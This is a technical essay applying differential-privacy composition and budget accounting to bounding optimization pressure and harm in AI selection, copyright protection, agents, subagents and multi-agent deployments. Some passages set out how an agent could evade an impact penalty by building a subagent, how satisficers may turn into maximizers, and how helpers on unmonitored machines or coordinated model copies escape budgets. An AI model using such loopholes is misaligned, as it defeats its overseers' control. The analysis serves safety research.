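The inequality applies to selection when the system replaces the first dataset and the base distribution replaces the second. It then bounds the probability that the system causes any given harm.

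### Basic and advanced composition

Under basic composition, losses simply add. If each of k analyses is (ε, δ)-differentially private, all of them together are (kε, kδ)-differentially private. The advanced composition theorem of Dwork and colleagues gives a smaller total in exchange for some extra slack δ′. The total slack is then kδ + δ′, and the total ε is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(exp(ε) − 1)

If 10,000 queries each have ε = 0.01 and no slack, basic composition gives a total ε of 100. Advanced composition, with an added slack of 10⁻⁶, gives a total of about 6.3 (5.3 + 1.0). The largest allowed density ratio falls from about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to about 520.

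The saving arises because positive and negative privacy losses partly cancel. Suppose each query has a yes-or-no answer, and the program gives the true answer with probability 50.25% and the false answer otherwise. If one person's record decides the true answer, a true answer has a privacy loss of +0.01 and a false one a loss of −0.01, so the average loss is only 0.00005. Over 10,000 answers, the total loss averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A total of 100 would require every answer to be true, and a total above 6.3 occurs in fewer than one run in a million.

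Dwork and colleagues proved the general version of this. If ε caps the max-divergence in both directions, the KL divergence, which is the average loss, is at most ε(exp(ε) − 1), or roughly ε². The average total therefore grows with kε², and random variation around it grows with ε√k. The extra slack covers the rare runs in which the losses add up to much more than average. Smith (2025) points out in *Lecture 10* of a course on privacy that kε is the best possible bound on the total when no slack is allowed.

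### Spending that depends on earlier results

In advanced composition, an analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but must fix the number of queries and the ε of each one in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens without this restriction. One of its examples is a program that keeps running queries until an answer exceeds some threshold, so nobody knows beforehand how many it will run.

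Basic composition still works here, because the sum of the ε values actually used bounds the loss. But putting those values into the advanced formula can give a total that is too low. The running loss behaves like a random walk, and the formula limits how far the walk is likely to have gone at a moment fixed in advance. An analyst who watches the loss can stop just when it is unusually high. A random walk that continues long enough will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the square root of the number of steps.

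Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this problem:

- **A privacy filter** has a fixed budget. Before each query, it decides whether the query can go ahead without breaking the guarantee for the whole interaction.
- **A privacy odometer** has no fixed budget. It reports a running upper bound on the loss, and with high probability all of its reports are correct.

Filters cost little. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, built one that allows another query as long as

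√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½Σε²

stays within the budget, where Σε² is the sum of the squares of all the values of ε, including the next one. For 10,000 queries at 0.01, this sum is 1 and the required budget is about 5.8. The 2016 filter needs about 8.6 for the same queries. Because only the sum of squares matters, the budget of 5.8 could instead pay for 100 queries at 0.1, or for a mixture that the analyst settles on along the way.

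An odometer's bound must hold at every moment, so it is slightly looser than a filter's. One of the three odometers from Whitehouse and colleagues, tuned to be tightest near this point, gives a bound of about 6.2 after the same 10,000 queries. Rogers and colleagues proved that some gap between odometers and filters is unavoidable, though it nearly vanishes when the slack is very small. An odometer also gives no guarantee in advance. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains that its final reading can depend on the data. A safety team would therefore need a filter to limit a run, though it could use an odometer to investigate one.

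Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that a filter can exceed its budget if it tracks the whole probability distribution of each query's loss instead of a single number. This can happen when two queries are hard to rank, for example because one tends to have moderate losses and the other has rare but extreme ones. An analyst can wait to see how the first answers turn out, then pick whichever kind of query does more damage from there. The filter stays within every possible budget only if the allowed queries, and all combinations of them, can be ranked from least to most revealing. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) found the same problem in a technique widely used to train models privately. For (ε, δ) budgets, however, Regehr and colleagues show that both parameters end up larger than intended by a factor that grows only slowly with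 the number of rounds and with 1/ε and 1/δ.

Another idea is to let the filter use the loss that has actually occurred. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, prove that this can allow arbitrarily many more queries under the same guarantee, but that obvious ways of doing it fail. For example, suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing everything and otherwise reveals nothing. The loss stays at zero until a query reveals everything, so a filter that used only the loss so far would keep allowing queries until that happened. The filter also has to count the risk taken by each query that revealed nothing.

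### Hard selection gets no discount

Privacy accounting and selection both track the logarithm of a density ratio, so the same theorems can apply to both. How a system selects determines whether it benefits from advanced composition. The privacy papers do not cover selection by a proxy, but two short derivations from their definitions show when advanced composition helps.

For hard selection, a quantilizer whose cut-off falls between two options at every step has a log ratio of exactly ln(1/q) at each step of every run. No terms cancel, so the total after T steps is T ln(1/q).

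Slack does not help either. Let S be the set of all runs the quantilizer can produce. Its probability is 1 under the quantilizer and qᵀ under the base distribution, so the inequality that defines (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires 1 ≤ exp(ε) · qᵀ + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ T ln(1/q) + ln(1 − δ)

With δ = 10⁻⁶, the saving is one millionth of a nat.

Dwork and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it requires the divergence to be capped in both directions. Some options have positive probability under the base distribution but zero under the quantilizer, so the divergence of the base distribution from the quantilizer is infinite. Regehr and colleagues mention an analysis that always outputs 0 on one dataset and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability on the other. In terms of selection, this is a ½-quantilizer. They call it degenerate and exclude it from their main theorem, since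 nobody uses such analyses in practice.

### Soft selection does

For soft selection, take a policy whose log ratio X stays between −ε and ε at each step, whatever happened before. It makes some options slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, but excludes none. The derivation has three steps:

1. Averaged over the policy's own choices, exp(−X) equals 1, because the base probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Between −ε and ε, the curve exp(−x) lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends. Together these facts imply that the average of X is at most ε(exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1), which is about ε²/2 when ε is small.
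2. At each step, X differs from its average by a random amount that has a mean of zero and a range of at most 2ε. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the sum of these differences over T steps exceeds ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ.
3. Except with probability δ, the total log ratio is therefore at most ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1). Call this total B. Any event with base probability b then has a probability of at most exp(B) · b + δ under the policy.

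Whitehouse and colleagues give the same total for advanced composition, and it is slightly tighter than the 2010 version. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is 5.8 nats.

The formula of Korbak and colleagues multiplies base probabilities by exp(r/β). Policies that apply it to each step separately are soft in this sense when rewards have a limited range. If that range is R, setting β = R/ε keeps every log ratio between −ε and ε.

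A fair comparison also has to consider how much each method improves the score. Suppose options at each step have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hard rule discards the worst 1% of options. A soft rule makes every option in the better half 1% or 2% more likely and every option in the worse half less likely by the same percentage. The table gives totals over 10,000 steps:

| Rule at each step | Gain in total score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible log ratio (nats) | Bound on log ratio with a slack of 10⁻⁶ (nats) |
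|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the worst 1% | 50 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Shift probabilities by 1% | 25 | 0.5 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Shift probabilities by 2% | 50 | 2 | 198 | 12.5 |

The 2% shift gains as much as discarding the worst 1% of options, but its total is an eighth as large when the slack is one in a million. Discarding has the larger total because it removes those options in every run, so the runs that remain are a tiny fraction of ordinary behaviour.

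The number of options also matters. If there are only two equally common options, a quantilizer with q = 0.99 can't discard either. It lowers the probability of the worse option from 50% to 49.5% and raises that of the better one to 50.5%, which is the same as the soft rule with a 1% shift.

The discount disappears if selection is strong and the run is short. Suppose a soft policy can at most halve or double any option's probability at each of 40 steps. With a slack of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 32 nats, more than the 27.7 nats from adding the caps. The formula gives a lower total only after 62 steps, and over very long runs it saves at most two-thirds. For the 40-step planner, softening the selection while keeping the same cap would therefore not improve the guarantee at this slack.

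Best-of-n sampling lies between hard and soft selection. Its log ratio can be far below zero when all n draws are poor. With continuous scores and n = 4 at each of 40 steps, the total log ratio could in principle reach 55 nats, but it exceeds 43 in only about one run in a million.

### When the slack is larger than the risk

The slack δ is an additional probability of harm, so it has to be small compared with the probability of the disaster that an overseer wants to prevent. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹² under ordinary behaviour. For the soft policy with ε = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, a slack of 10⁻⁶ gives a bound of about 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the slack. The disaster could then be a million times as likely as under ordinary behaviour and still satisfy the guarantee.

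The total grows slowly as the slack shrinks, because it depends on the slack only through the square root of its logarithm. With a slack of 10⁻¹⁰, the total rises from 5.8 to 7.3 nats, and the bound on the probability of the disaster falls to about 1.6 in a billion. By comparison, knowing only that the run's KL divergence is at most 0.5 nats would allow a probability as high as 2.2%.

A filter can remove all the slack if the system has access to its own probabilities and those of the base distribution. Before each choice, the filter takes the total log ratio so far and adds the largest log ratio the choice could have. If the sum would exceed a budget B, the system follows the base distribution for the rest of the run. No run can then have a density ratio above exp(B), so any event with base probability b has a probability of at most exp(B) · b. Choices with negative log ratios lower the total,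 which leaves more of the budget for later choices.

This filter can use the ratios that actually occurred because it first checks the largest possible ratio, which rules out the rare unlimited losses in the earlier example. With a budget of 5.8 nats, it would interrupt the soft policy in at most about one run in a million and limit the probability of the disaster to about 3 in 10 billion. A quantilizer with the same budget could discard the worst 1% of its options at each of about 577 steps before it had to stop selecting.

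### When the optimizer supplies the randomness

The composition theorems of Dwork and colleagues already allow for an adversary who chooses every query, and even every pair of datasets, in response to earlier answers. But they assume that the program randomizing the answers can be trusted. In selection, the system that searches for high scores also supplies the randomness. Training that rewards high scores pushes it to take the favoured option every time, which would end the cancellation. Something outside the optimizer therefore has to enforce the cap, such as a sampler that mixes the system's preferences with the base distribution.

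Even with the cap enforced, an optimizer can push every step in the same direction. With the 1% shift, the soft policy chooses from the better-scoring half 5,050 times in 10,000 on average, instead of 5,000. Suppose the proxy gives the worse half higher scores, and harm occurs if at least 5,100 choices come from that half. This happens in about 2.3% of runs under the base distribution and about 16% under the soft policy. Both the KL and (ε, δ) guarantees allow this increase. Privacy accounting protects well against harms that are extremely rare under the base distribution, but a steady bias can still make a fairly common harm several times as frequent.

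A small divergence also does not correct errors in the proxy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proved, in a simple setting with rewards between 0 and 1, that keeping a model close to its starting point is not enough to prevent reward hacking when the training data covers some options poorly.

### Copyright budgets for language models

The most developed use of these ideas in AI is copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) introduced near access-freeness, which limits how far a model can diverge from a safe model trained without the protected work. If the safe model would almost never reproduce a passage, a model with a small enough max-divergence from it would also almost never do so. The copied passage corresponds to the planner's harmful sequence.

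The original guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that it does not extend to many prompts. The paper also proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still enable verbatim copying.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) extends the limit to a whole response. At each token, it blends a safe model, called the anchor, with a stronger model that may have memorized protected text. The token budgets add up to a total for the response, and the budget for each token depends on how much of that total remains.

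In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) checked whether those totals are small enough to rule out copying. A limit of K nats does not exclude a passage if the anchor's own probability of producing it is at least exp(−K), whichever Rényi divergence is used. For typical 50-token extracts from protected books, that probability is about exp(−160). At the original method's setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats, which does not exclude such an extract. At 0.5 nats per token, the budget is 100 nats, and the guarantee still allows a typical extract with a probability of up to 63%. The accounting itself was correct, with no overspending in more than 100,000 responses, but the budgets were too large to rule out the copying they were supposed to prevent.

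Best-of-n sampling from the anchor alone does much better for a single response. With n = 64, the max-divergence is at most ln 64, or 4.2 nats, however long the response is. The probability of producing a typical extract is then below 10⁻⁶⁷. Over several responses the limits add in full, so after 38 responses the total is close to 160 nats, where the bound would exclude nothing. Reaching that total would require a scoring model that colludes with the user. Vetting the scorer makes this unlikely but doesn't change the mathematical guarantee.

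Vijayavallabh also had language models judge how useful the responses were. At 0.5 nats per token, anchored decoding was no better than the anchor alone, while best-of-64 was clearly better. But best-of-64 needs far more computation, and selection did worse than anchored decoding when both had the same amount. Another variant filtered on the log ratios that actually occurred, like the filter described above. Choosing the best of 64 continuations for every ten tokens gave better responses than this variant under the same total of 83 nats. No configuration combined a checkable guarantee, a practical number of queries, competitive quality and an acceptable amount of computation.

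Like the quantilizer's guarantee, all of these limits are only as good as the base distribution, which here is the anchor. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained anchors on the protected passages, best-of-64 reproduced the passages up to seven times as often as the anchor did. This was within the guarantee, which allowed a factor of 64.

### Risk budgets for agents

Some recent systems apply the idea of a filter to agents. *RATION* (2026) limits the risk that an agent accumulates during a task, and in sandboxed tests it substantially improved security while preserving the agent's usefulness. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) can block an action that would be allowed on its own if it would take several agents over a shared limit.

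These systems address the weakness of per-decision limits, but the composition theorems do not prove them safe. The theorems apply to density ratios, which a system can calculate from known probabilities. A risk score is an estimate, and if it leaves out a danger, the sum of the scores leaves it out too. An agent that optimizes against the score may also seek out actions whose risk the score understates. Sandboxed tests can show that a budget stops known attacks, but they are weaker evidence about attacks the designers did not anticipate.

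Any budget also needs a clear scope. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy in systems that answer questions from a document collection, concludes that a reported ε is meaningful only if its publisher also states what it protects, which interactions it covers and what counts as a release. Anyone reporting a safety budget of 6 nats similarly needs to state the base distribution, the slack, and whether the total covers one task or everything the system does in a year.

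## Splitting decisions and delegating to subagents

The effect of a limit on each decision depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a planner chooses among 1,024 plans, each made of ten yes-or-no settings, and operators are equally likely to pick any of them. If the planner treats the whole plan as one choice with q = 1/2, it keeps the better 512 plans and picks one at random. If it decides the settings one at a time, with q = 1/2 each time, only one plan is left.

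| How the planner divides the choice | Options at each choice | Plans left | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 1,024 | 512 | 1 bit |
| Two choices | 32 | 256 | 2 bits |
| Five choices | 4 | 32 | 5 bits |
| Ten choices | 2 | 1 | 10 bits |

Suppose one of the plans is disastrous and operators pick it about 0.1% of the time. A planner that makes one choice picks it at most 0.2% of the time, but one that makes ten choices may pick it every time. For a language model that writes a 500-token plan, q = 1/2 allows one bit of selection if applied to the whole plan and up to 500 bits if applied to each token.

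### The same behaviour should get the same total

A sound measure of optimization pressure should give the same total however we divide the behaviour into decisions. The q of each decision changes with the division. An auditor finds q = 1/2 for each of the ten settings when examining them separately, but q = 1/1,024 for the finished plan. The average number of bits per decision changes too, because the same planner uses one bit per setting or ten bits per plan.

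Summed KL divergence passes, because the chain rule gives a total of ten bits whether or not the decision is split. Discounting can make the total depend on how finely the steps are divided. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an event 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37. If a developer divides every step into ten and keeps the same factor, the weight of that event falls to 0.00004. Tying the discount to clock time avoids the problem.

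The max-divergence of the whole trajectory also passes, since it depends only on the probabilities of complete plans. Adding up the worst case at each step can give a higher figure. For example, suppose operators choose evenly between projects A and B, then evenly between two versions. A system picks A 90% of the time and then chooses a version at random, but when it picks B it always chooses version 1. The largest density ratios at the two steps are 1.8 and 2, which multiply to 3.6, yet no complete plan is more than 1.8 times as likely as it is when operators choose. The stepwise total errs by overestimating the divergence, and the size of the overestimate depends on how the choice is divided into steps.

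Both measures can still miss selection outside the record they cover. Suppose half of all operators would hand the 1,024 plans to a search program that returns the highest-scoring one. A planner that always does this uses one bit, and its record leaves out the ten bits the program uses to pick a plan.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set target. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that an easy way for such an agent to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, unless others penalize it for being a maximizer. For an agent that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may also be simpler than working out a complicated plan. A commenter added that a satisficer unable to change its own code could build a separate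 maximizer.

Another commenter described a case where the only acceptable plan is for a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, which she can exchange for ten. As a satisficer she would keep the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would take the ten, which raises her expected prize to nine.

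The argument depends on what the satisficer caps. Armstrong's satisficer caps the expected score, so it would accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips. One reader preferred to cap the score of each outcome at nine, which would make an uncapped maximizer a poor replacement. But an agent that maximizes a capped score can still optimize hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, points out in *Mild optimization* that such an agent would prefer a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance, however much extra effort that took.

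Yudkowsky calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer. Extra optimization can also arise without building a new agent, because at many points in its reasoning an agent could take the top-ranked option as easily as a random good one.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much damage small lapses can do when an agent can rewrite itself. Their agent may accept any action, including a change to its own code, whose expected discounted value is within ε of the best. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. By step t, the agent's expected future value can fall short of the best attainable by as much as

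min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow because, when the agent approves a change that does harm only at step t, it discounts that harm by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at the start, 1.5 by step 500, and the full attainable value of 100 after about 920 steps.

Errors in the agent's knowledge cause a bounded loss rather than compounding in this way. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε, the loss stays below 2ε/(1 − γ), because a perfect optimizer never makes a change that looks worse according to that nearly correct function. These are worst cases for an agent with unlimited power to rewrite itself and nobody to correct it.

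### How a subagent escapes an impact penalty

Impact penalties are another way to restrain a single agent. One of these, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve various side goals, on the theory that a large gain in ability is a dangerous gain in power. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong showed how an agent could avoid such a penalty by building a subagent.

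The agent lives on a grid and earns a reward when any robot first reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how the agent's ability to get a red button pressed, if it tried, compares with a baseline. That ability is γᵈ when the agent is d moves from the red button. The agent can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts.

One baseline is the situation that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest turn. The agent escapes this version in three steps:

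1. It assembles the subagent without legs and programs it to stand still for two turns, then do whatever it likes.
2. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. The quickest way to get the red button pressed is still for the agent to walk there itself, so its ability has not changed and there is no penalty.
3. It does nothing from then on. Its actual behaviour now matches the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

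A stricter baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, when it was eight moves from the red button. If only increases in ability count and γ = 0.9, walking right next to the button incurs a penalty of 0.9 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.47, so the agent has to take a long detour to the blue button. A subagent can walk straight past the red button without any penalty because the agent itself is still eight moves away.

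This works only if the agent gives up some control. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent could get the button pressed in one move, and the penalty would apply. The subagent also has to avoid stepping on the red button on its way, whereas the original rule kept the agent from even being able to press it easily.

A penalty for losing ability is harder to avoid. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty, so it has to keep the subagent obedient.

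An agent can exploit the loophole without a subagent. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it could pass the red button without penalty because it could no longer turn towards the button. The penalty depends on the agent's own future options, so the agent can lower it by restricting those options. Relative reachability, which penalizes making states of the world harder to reach, is more robust with the stricter baseline.

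### What the quantilizer's bound covers

A quantilizer's guarantee does not depend on the agent's own abilities. Its limit of 1/q times the ordinary cost applies to any kind of harm, so an action's cost can include all later harm, including harm done by a helper and any helpers it creates. If the base probability of creating a dangerous helper is h, the quantilizer creates one with probability at most h/q. MIRI made this point briefly when it announced quantilizers, noting that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

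In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Yudkowsky is more hopeful and argues that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to build a maximizer. They differ partly because of what the agent samples. Yudkowsky describes a quantilizer that aims for a random outcome among the best 1%, so building a helper that forces one particular outcome would defeat its purpose. Taylor's quantilizer samples actions, and if launching a powerful helper is a common action with a high score, the quantilizer will often launch one. The bound is compatible with Demski and Garrabrant's objection because it limits how often the agent builds any given successor but doesn't make the agent prefer mild ones.

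The bound also assumes that an action has the same consequences whoever takes it. Suppose operators usually check a helper's work, but the quantilizer launches the same helper without checking. The launch is then more dangerous, and records of past launches understate the harm. Treating the launch and the later checks as one policy solves this, but the density ratios multiply again if they are treated as separate choices. The ratios also multiply along a chain of successors. If each agent picks its successor with q = 1/2, ten generations can make a harmful lineage 1,024 times as likely as usual, as with the ten settings.

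### When launching helpers is ordinary

MIRI's reply relies on delegation being bizarre under the base distribution, but delegation is no longer bizarre in software work. A guide by the programmer Simon Willison describes coding agents that start specialist subagents, often with their own instructions and tools, to review code, run tests or find bugs.

The bound still holds when launches are routine, because it depends on how often ordinary launches are dangerous. Suppose operators start a helper in 40% of tasks, and one launch in 1,000 gives the helper an open-ended goal and broad permissions. Then h is 0.04%, and a system with q = 0.1 may start such a helper in up to 0.4% of tasks. A proxy that counts finished tasks could push the system towards this limit, because a helper with broad permissions runs into fewer obstacles. If developers then use the system's own logs as the new base distribution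 and apply q = 0.1 again, the limit rises to 4%, and after another round to 40%.

The rate h is also hard to estimate. The danger of a launch depends on the helper's instructions, its tools and the model behind it. If a company replaces that model with a more capable one, the same command may have very different effects, and earlier records are little help in predicting them. The factor of 1/q still holds, but the quantity it multiplies is unknown.

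### Counting a helper's choices as the agent's own

Yudkowsky proposes that the optimizing power of anything an agent creates should count towards the agent's total. This is simple in principle with KL divergence, because the chain rule applies to a joint record of the agent and its helpers. In the search-program example, the planner's one bit and the program's ten bits add up to eleven.

Developers would have to identify every helper, record its choices and decide what ordinary behaviour in its position would be. Software that launches subagents can keep the records. A fixed script the agent wrote needs no separate count, because the agent's own output already includes the choices that went into the script. Outside services and hired contractors are harder to account for, since they may do a lot of searching that the agent's developers never see.

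Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder, which the agent could send rolling to the blue button in place of a robot. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to go south, but a robot with a fixed program has no more choice about its route than the boulder does. Defining a helper very broadly also causes problems. One commenter noted that the penalty did not distinguish people from subagents, and that a simple change meant to close the loophole would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too capable.

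In a research agenda on aligning advanced AI, Taylor et al. (2016) observe that nobody yet knew how to measure optimization in general, which made it hard to penalize. Divergence from a base distribution is one such measure, but it requires a suitable base distribution. They suggest removing the incentive to outsource computation, so that developers could tune a system's abilities to be just good enough without worrying that it would acquire more.

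### Passing on the remaining budget

Another fix is to give each subagent a share of the parent's remaining budget. Several recent systems do this for ordinary resources. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a team of four research agents in which two got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. They propose limiting tokens, calls, time and money, and requiring that the budgets a parent hands out total no more than its own.

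*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that a rule of this kind limits the whole team's consumption. An agent without helpers stays within its own budget. If each helper's team stays within that helper's budget, the parent's team uses at most the parent's own consumption plus the helpers' budgets, and the rule keeps that sum within the parent's budget. Retries count against the same budget.

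The same induction works for max-divergence if every cap holds after every possible history. An agent with a budget of ten bits could use two itself and give four to each of two subagents, and no joint sequence of actions would be more than 1,024 times as likely as usual.

A limit on computing resources is no substitute for this. Suppose a team can draw 1,000 samples in total. If it uses them all for one best-of-1,000 choice, the density ratio is at most 1,000, or about ten bits. If it makes 500 choices between two samples each, the combined ratio can reach 2⁵⁰⁰, or 500 bits. A sample budget therefore fails the test of division.

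Helpers must also share the budget instead of each receiving a copy. Yudkowsky suggests that building a helper with the same degree of mildness might count as mild. But if an agent limited to one bit creates nine helpers with the same limit, the team can use ten bits.

Some other safety properties can be copied without this problem. One is the requirement that any agent a system creates also obey shutdown commands, since one helper's obedience does not limit another's. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies this requirement. It proves a limit on the probability of a safety failure for agents that create others, provided that they learn their safety objectives accurately and plan nearly optimally. It also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate the requirement, though checks over a fixed period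 are feasible.

A team of agents can exceed its budget even when every agent follows the allocation rules. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that is allowed two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the confirmation gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns its allowance to B. B makes a second payment and then A's goes through, so the team has made three payments on a budget of two.

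Zhu and Wang's protocol counts an uncertain payment against the budget until reliable evidence shows that it did not happen. It also handles helpers with more than one parent. If two branches of a project pass the same helper a reference to the same allowance, the helper receives that allowance only once. The protocol stayed within budget in tests with crashes, repeated messages and broken connections, but these tests did not involve live language models.

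The guarantee requires that every payment pass through a gateway that checks the budget. The gateway doesn't need to recognize helpers, because a program without an allowance can't pay. Selection has no such natural checkpoint, so a helper that an agent starts on an unmonitored computer can compare a million plans without permission, and the parent's budget covers this only if someone discovers the helper.

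### Limiting outcomes

A limit on outcomes does not require a list of helpers, because damage is part of the outcome whoever causes it. Developers instead have to identify which features of the world matter and predict what state they would be in under ordinary behaviour.

If the baseline includes operators who launch the same helpers, an outcome limit is never stricter than an equal limit on the agent's own actions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because outcomes depend only on the actions and on an environment that is the same for the agent and the baseline. To catch a dangerous helper that has become common, developers need a different baseline, such as results from before operators used helpers.

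Taylor et al. discuss an early proposal of this kind by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The proposal summarizes the world in a few variables, predicts them once with the agent acting and once with it doing nothing, and penalizes the distance between the two predictions. A helper could still do damage that the variables don't capture. The penalty can also count the benefits of success as impact. If an agent builds a house for someone, that person's life will normally change in many ways, so the agent could reduce the penalty by finishing the house and then keeping the owner out.

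## One budget for many deployments and cooperating agents

If each of a million independent deployments has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ = 63%

To bring the chance of at least one failure down to 1%, a developer would have to cut each deployment's chance to about one in 100 million. If each deployment's risk doubles instead, as q = 1/2 allows, the chance of at least one failure rises to 86%.

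If a million deployments each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, even if the deployments are not independent. If they share an error that makes them all fail together, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a million failures at once, and otherwise there are none. For harms that add up across deployments, a cap on each deployment still limits the expected total. A limit on the group is necessary for harms that need many deployments to act together, such as thousands of trading programs selling in the same minute.

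### Forecasting failures from small tests

A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To learn more from small tests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If a deployment receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad response is

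1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The most dangerous queries often contribute much of this risk, and a small test may not include any of them. The team therefore extrapolated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Let p be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory suggests that −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by about the same factor. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 360,000. If the line continues, one query in 100,000 will have a probability above 1 in 3,600.

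Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad response were off by a factor of about 20 on average when the test had 1,000 queries. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a bad response.

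The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Attackers who adapt their requests break this assumption, as do agents that steer towards situations their proxy overrates. The experiments used models from 2024 and at most 500,000 simulated queries, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

### Agents that look ordinary one at a time

The formula for the probability of at least one bad response also assumes that each response is drawn independently. If agents coordinate, their behaviour as a group can be very unusual even when each agent's behaviour is not.

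Suppose m agents act with a joint distribution P, and agent i, viewed alone, acts with distribution Pᵢ. Under the base distribution, the agents act independently with distributions b₁ to bₘ. The logarithm of the group's density ratio splits into parts:

ln(P / b₁b₂…bₘ) = ln(P₁/b₁) + … + ln(Pₘ/bₘ) + ln(P / P₁P₂…Pₘ)

Averaging over the group's own behaviour gives

KL(group) = KL(agent 1) + … + KL(agent m) + total correlation

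Total correlation is the KL divergence of the agents' joint action distribution from the product of their individual action distributions. It equals the sum of the agents' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only if the agents act independently.

Suppose 41 agents each flip a fair coin, but their results always match. Under the base distribution, the flips would be independent. Each agent still gets heads half the time, so each agent's divergence from the base distribution is zero. But 41 independent flips have 41 bits of entropy and the matching flips have only one, so the group's divergence is 40 bits. As with the single toss that made all 40 of a planner's choices risky or safe, a harm that requires every coin to show heads now occurs in half of all runs.

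No amount of data about one agent at a time would reveal this. An auditor could instead compare agents side by side, or examine each choice together with everything the agent saw. If the agents agree because they all read the same random number, each choice is certain once the auditor knows that number. Each agent then diverges by one bit, and the sum, 41 bits, is a valid upper bound on the group's 40 bits. A cap on each agent therefore guarantees a limit on the group if the cap holds for every possible input and the agents have no other link, such as a hidden channel.

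The identity also requires agents to act independently under the base distribution, but people often don't. For example, many traders sell on the same bad news. A developer who assumed independence would count this ordinary herding as divergence, so the comparison should use records of how people behave as a group.

### Whether copies of a model act independently

Recent language models can behave much like the coins. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four copies of a model. Each copy decided, without communicating with the others, whether to participate in an activity. The group did best if a third of its members took part. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the task.

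When each agent had a different identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash agents chose almost independently. When all four agents saw the same identifier, the average participation rate hardly changed, but 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with 19% and 22% for independent agents. For Sol, this implies a total correlation of at least about 2 bits, out of a possible 2.8.

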